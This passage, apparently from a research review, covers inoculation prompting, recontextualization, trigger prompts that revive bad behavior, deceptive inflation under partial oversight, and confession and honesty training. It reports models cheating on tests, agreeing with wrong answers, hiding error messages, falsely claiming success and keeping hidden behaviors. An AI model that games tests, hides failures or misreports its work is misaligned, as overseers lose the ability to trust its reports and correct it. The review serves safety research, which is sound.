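| Python solutions that work only for the one test shown | Cheating on tests | To write code that passes only that test |
| Restaurant reviews in which any mention of ambiance goes with a high score | Scoring by topic | That reviews about ambiance have higher scores |
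| Math conversations in which the user's answer is always right | Agreeing with wrong answers | That the user's answer is correct |
| Persuasive but abusive Reddit replies | Abuse | To write a mean and disrespectful reply |

With suitable wording, the method reduced the unwanted habit in all four tests. In the coding test, every training example was a cheat, yet two of the four prompts produced models that did better than before training. The models could still learn Python syntax and how to follow instructions from the cheats.

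Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, repeated the coding test with newer models, using the version of the method that Dymkiewicz and colleagues developed. These are the rates of cheating on new problems:

| Model | No request to cheat: trained without inoculation | No request to cheat: trained with inoculation | Request to cheat: before training | Request to cheat: trained with inoculation |
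|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3% | 4.9% | 31.5% | 75.6% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5% | 5.3% | 96.9% | 80.1% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1% | 5.7% | 40.1% | 80.9% |

The models almost stopped cheating unless asked to, but two of the three became much more willing to cheat on request than before training. This version also adds clean examples, so the prompt may not account for the whole improvement.

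*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff et al., 2025) studied *emergent misalignment*, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior starts to behave badly in general. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may also express anti-human views. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompts greatly reduced the general bad behavior with three datasets. But the models kept the narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, perhaps because the prompt described malice rather than the habit itself.

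Tan and colleagues also found that a prompt that mentioned writing code but no errors didn't prevent the broader misalignment, while a similar prompt that mentioned subtle errors did. "Write code" is likewise a true description of a program with a security flaw, but it leaves out the flaw.

They suggest that inoculation works by making the bad behavior less surprising. Imitation changes a model most when the recorded answer was unlikely. In a standard language model, training pushes up the score of each recorded word in proportion to 1 minus the word's probability. If a word has a probability of 0.01 under an ordinary prompt, the push is proportional to 0.99. If a request for bad advice has already raised the probability to 0.9, the push is proportional to only 0.1, so there is less pressure on the model to change its behavior in general.

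Wichers and colleagues' results mostly fit this account. In four of five cases, prompts that produced more of the bad behavior before training usually worked better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The account doesn't explain the fifth case, where inoculation worked even though none of the prompts made the untrained model cheat. Small changes in wording also mattered. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced agreement with wrong answers far more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond".

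### How close this is to hindsight relabeling

Wichers and colleagues cite hindsight experience replay once, in a list of methods that make a model's output depend on particular tokens or instructions. They say their method differs because it doesn't need labels that separate good outputs from bad ones. Tan and colleagues don't make the connection in their main text. Still, the techniques are clearly similar, since both leave the behavior as it is and change the instruction to fit it.

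Relabeling and inoculation have nearly opposite purposes, however. A developer who relabels an attempt as "put the mug on the counter" wants the robot to obey that instruction later, while a developer who inoculates a model hopes nobody will give the added instruction again. Inoculation also usually adds one fixed request for the bad behavior to many examples, so the developer has to know in advance what that behavior is. A describer who watches each attempt could name a problem nobody had expected.

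*Recontextualization*, which Azarbal and colleagues introduced in late 2025, is closer to hindsight relabeling in its timing, because the instruction changes after the model has responded. The model first answers under a prompt that discourages misbehavior, then trains on the answer as though the prompt had permitted misbehavior (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, *Conditional misalignment*, 2026). If the model solved a coding problem honestly after a warning not to cheat, it would train on that solution under a prompt that allows cheating. This teaches it to behave well even with permission to misbehave. The new prompt doesn't describe what the model did, so this is not honest relabeling either.

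The closest test of honest relabeling was discouraging. Dubiński and colleagues discuss experiments at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90 percent when the prompt permitted cheating both while the model acted and while it was trained. In another version, the researchers took recorded attempts, rewrote the prompts so that they permitted cheating, and trained a model to imitate the attempts. This didn't prevent the broader misalignment, especially when the model worked as an agent.

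The two versions also used different training methods, so the timing of the prompt may not explain the whole difference. But timing could plausibly matter. A model that cheats against its instructions may leave signs of this in the trajectory, such as reasoning about how to avoid notice, and swapping in an instruction afterward that permits cheating doesn't explain why the model would hide it.

An experiment by Dubiński and colleagues offers some support. They trained GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions, with a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When the prompt was present after training, 11.6 percent of the model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself in response to that prompt, compared with 21.6 percent if another model had written them. Training a model on its own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3-32B.

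Results for reinforcement learning are also mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models exploited a flaw in a test almost every time during training and almost never after the researchers removed the added instruction. But *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that inoculation reduced cheating only partially and inconsistently, with average rates between 23 and 45 percent across four test conditions.

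### When the label becomes a trigger

After inoculation, a model can still behave badly when its prompt contains certain words. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on a dataset that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, all in an unusual format. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31 percent of replies when a question used that format. They then trained ten models with the added prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave the name in at most 1 percent of replies when the prompt was absent, but the rate was close to 100 percent when it was present.

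Other prompts could bring the behavior back, including "When roleplaying, be funny!" and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters". The effect varied greatly between training runs. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) also found that unwanted traits could return under prompts that negated the training prompt or shared keywords with it. If robots learn similarly, an owner who says "put the mug in the fridge, and don't break a plate" could make the robot more likely to break one.

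This makes it harder to control who can trigger the behavior. After inoculation with clean examples, Africa and Holmes's models gave misaligned answers 12 to 32 percent of the time when someone typed the training prompt. They therefore replaced the prompt with a new token that has no spelling. They taught the model what the token meant, used it to label the bad examples, and removed it before deployment. Typing the English prompt then produced misaligned answers at most 8 percent of the time.

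A describer could similarly label dangerous attempts with a code that no owner can say. Jiang and colleagues found that an agent transfers less from codes than from sentences, which is a disadvantage for ordinary tasks but would be useful here. The protection is incomplete, though. Africa and Holmes's method failed for sycophancy and harassment, and an automated search with access to the model's weights found prompts that brought back much of the bad behavior in two of three models.

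### What the describer can't see

In the cases so far, the describer could have known about the bad behavior, but an agent can also act in ways that hide it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analyze this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare attempts and the agent learns to produce the kind they prefer. In their model, people see only part of what happens and form beliefs about the rest, so training favors the attempts that look best to them.

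In one example, an agent has to install two programs, and a person reads the log. The log shows an error if the second installation fails, unless the agent has used a command that suppresses error messages. A person who sees no error can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install the second program. Unless they are suspicious enough, they will prefer the log without the error, and the agent learns to hide its failures.

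Lang and colleagues prove a general result for cases where the same situation always looks the same to the overseer. It rests on a simple relationship, averaged over a policy's attempts:

apparent performance − actual performance = overestimation − underestimation

Suppose the best policy succeeds 80 percent of the time but appears to succeed 70 percent of the time, and training produces a policy that succeeds 60 percent of the time but appears to succeed 90 percent of the time. Apparent success minus actual success has risen from −10 to 30 points, so overestimation must have increased, underestimation must have decreased, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*. A robot might hide the pieces of a broken plate, for example. They call the decrease in underestimation *overjustification* when the agent does worse at the task in order to make a good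 impression. A robot might waste time holding every clean plate up to the camera.

The same arithmetic applies to Misra and colleagues' hidden reward, which is the probability that the describer would use the original instruction to describe the attempt. If the describer sees only camera images, this probability depends only on how the attempt looks on camera. An agent that maximizes it will choose whatever looks most like the requested task, even if a less convincing attempt would accomplish more of the task.

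An agent that only imitates described attempts doesn't search for the most convincing appearance of success. It can still learn to deceive if the describer mistakes some failed attempts for successes. Suppose the describer always labels a fake "installation complete" message as "install the program" but sometimes fails to recognize a real installation. The agent will gradually learn to fake the message instead of installing the program.

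The incentive to hide errors carries over less directly from comparisons to descriptions. A person comparing two attempts may prefer the one without an error message, but a describer doesn't have to prefer either. Suppose an agent installs one program, fails to install a second, and hides the error. If the log shows only the first installation, a careful describer writes "install the first program". This accurate description doesn't teach the agent to hide errors when asked to install both programs. It does teach the agent to suppress error messages when asked to install the first, which is another side effect the agent learns because the description omits it. If the describer instead assumes that no error means success and writes "install both programs", the agent learns to pass off failures as successes. Describers therefore have to report only what they saw.

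Lang and colleagues also show that some uncertainty can remain even if the training system knows exactly what people see and believe. If two outcomes always look the same to people, the system can't learn from their comparisons which one they would prefer. Descriptions have the same limit, because a describer can't use different words for behaviors they can't tell apart. In four small simulated experiments, ordinary RLHF never found the best policy. A version that accounted for the person's limited view found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

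### Agents that describe themselves

The agent has information that an outside describer may lack, such as the commands it ran and the errors it suppressed. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tested whether a model can learn to disclose such things. After its main answer, a version of GPT-5 Thinking wrote a *confession* that listed the instructions the model was supposed to follow, assessed whether it had followed each one, and noted any uncertainties. A separate reward model scored the confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score never affected the reward for the main answer.

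In one example, a user asked for a letter with alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" and "(18)" after its sentences to suggest that it had complied, although the counts were wrong. In its confession, it acknowledged that it hadn't met the requirement.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions without confessing in 4.4 percent of cases on average. OpenAI calculates this figure as a share of all cases, including those where the model behaved well. So if the model had broken its instructions in 20 percent of cases, it would have failed to confess 22 percent of its violations. OpenAI attributes most of the missed confessions to ambiguous instructions or mistakes the model hadn't noticed.

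OpenAI also trained a model using a weak judge, which the model could fool, to score both its main answers and its confessions. The model learned to cheat in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate. According to OpenAI, telling the truth was easier than inventing a story that would satisfy the judge. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and notes that confessions reveal bad behavior but don't prevent it.

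A confession is partly a judgment, because it compares the answer with the instructions. It also isn't used as a training label for the main answer. In hindsight relabeling, the description replaces the instruction, so if an agent described its own behavior, a false description would directly change what it learns.

Later research shows that models don't automatically stay honest about failure. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that had learned to admit when it failed an arithmetic puzzle. They then trained it 20 separate times with a reward only for correct answers. The resulting models solved between 34 and 49 percent of the puzzles, but they admitted between 26 and 90 percent of their failures and falsely claimed success in 9 to 28 percent of them.

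Tiny rounding differences in the computation changed how often a model admitted failure. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which didn't specify how a model should report its mistakes. The use of a neutral phrase also varied widely between runs when nothing determined it, but became almost perfectly consistent when the researchers tied the phrase to an explicit cue. Honesty therefore probably needs its own training signal, like the one OpenAI used. Keeping models closer to their original behavior on failed attempts also made their admissions more consistent, though the small models then solved fewer puzzles.

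Honesty training can carry over to new situations. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), models trained to admit simple factual mistakes also became more likely to reveal hidden objectives. But those objectives were only instructions in the prompt, and the models had little incentive to keep them secret. Conversely, *AuditBench* (2026) found that models given hidden behaviors, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, admitted them less often when also trained not to confess.

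Asking an agent what it would do is a poor substitute for asking what it did. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared models' predictions about themselves with their measured behavior and found a correlation of only 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact test questions, but predictions about "capable AI agents in general" did just as well, at 0.28. A report on a finished attempt can at least be checked against the trajectory.

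### More access and separate judgments

The most direct remedy for hidden behavior is to show the describer more of it. A describer with the full command history would see that the agent had suppressed error messages. Waiting before describing the behavior can also help, as in Liang and colleagues' work on delayed ratings. Lang and colleagues suggest combining a few evaluations based on full information with many based on partial information, which take fewer resources. They also suggest letting people question the agent about what they couldn't see, although this only works if the agent answers honestly.

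An outside describer can check an agent's account of what it did. If the agent reports installing two programs and the describer finds evidence of only one, a person can investigate. This works best when the describer doesn't rely on the agent's reasoning, since Lù and colleagues found a judge that repeated an agent's false claim of success.

*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest "personality" to report on the agent, using a small set of extra weights that are switched off while the main model works. Training this reporter therefore can't change the main model's behavior, whereas confession training adjusts weights that the model also uses for its ordinary work. The reporter still shares the rest of the network, so it may have access to information that an outside describer lacks.

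Descriptions don't indicate approval, but a developer could combine them with judgments that do. A describer would record everything an attempt did, including side effects, and a judge would decide how to use the attempt in training. If an attempt put the mug away but broke a plate, the judge could give it a restricted label or exclude it from the training data. Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method already depends on such a decision, because someone has to identify which examples are clean. Their results favor strict selection, since counting a bad example as clean did more harm than counting a clean one as bad.

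*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) labels training prompts with the kind of evaluation that produced the feedback, so that the model can learn how desired behavior differs between weak and strong oversight. The evidence so far is two deliberately small experiments.

If an agent breaks a plate and the describer leaves that out, a judge who reads only the description can't object to it. The judge therefore also needs access to the trajectory, at least for a sample of attempts and for any task where an unreported side effect could do serious harm.
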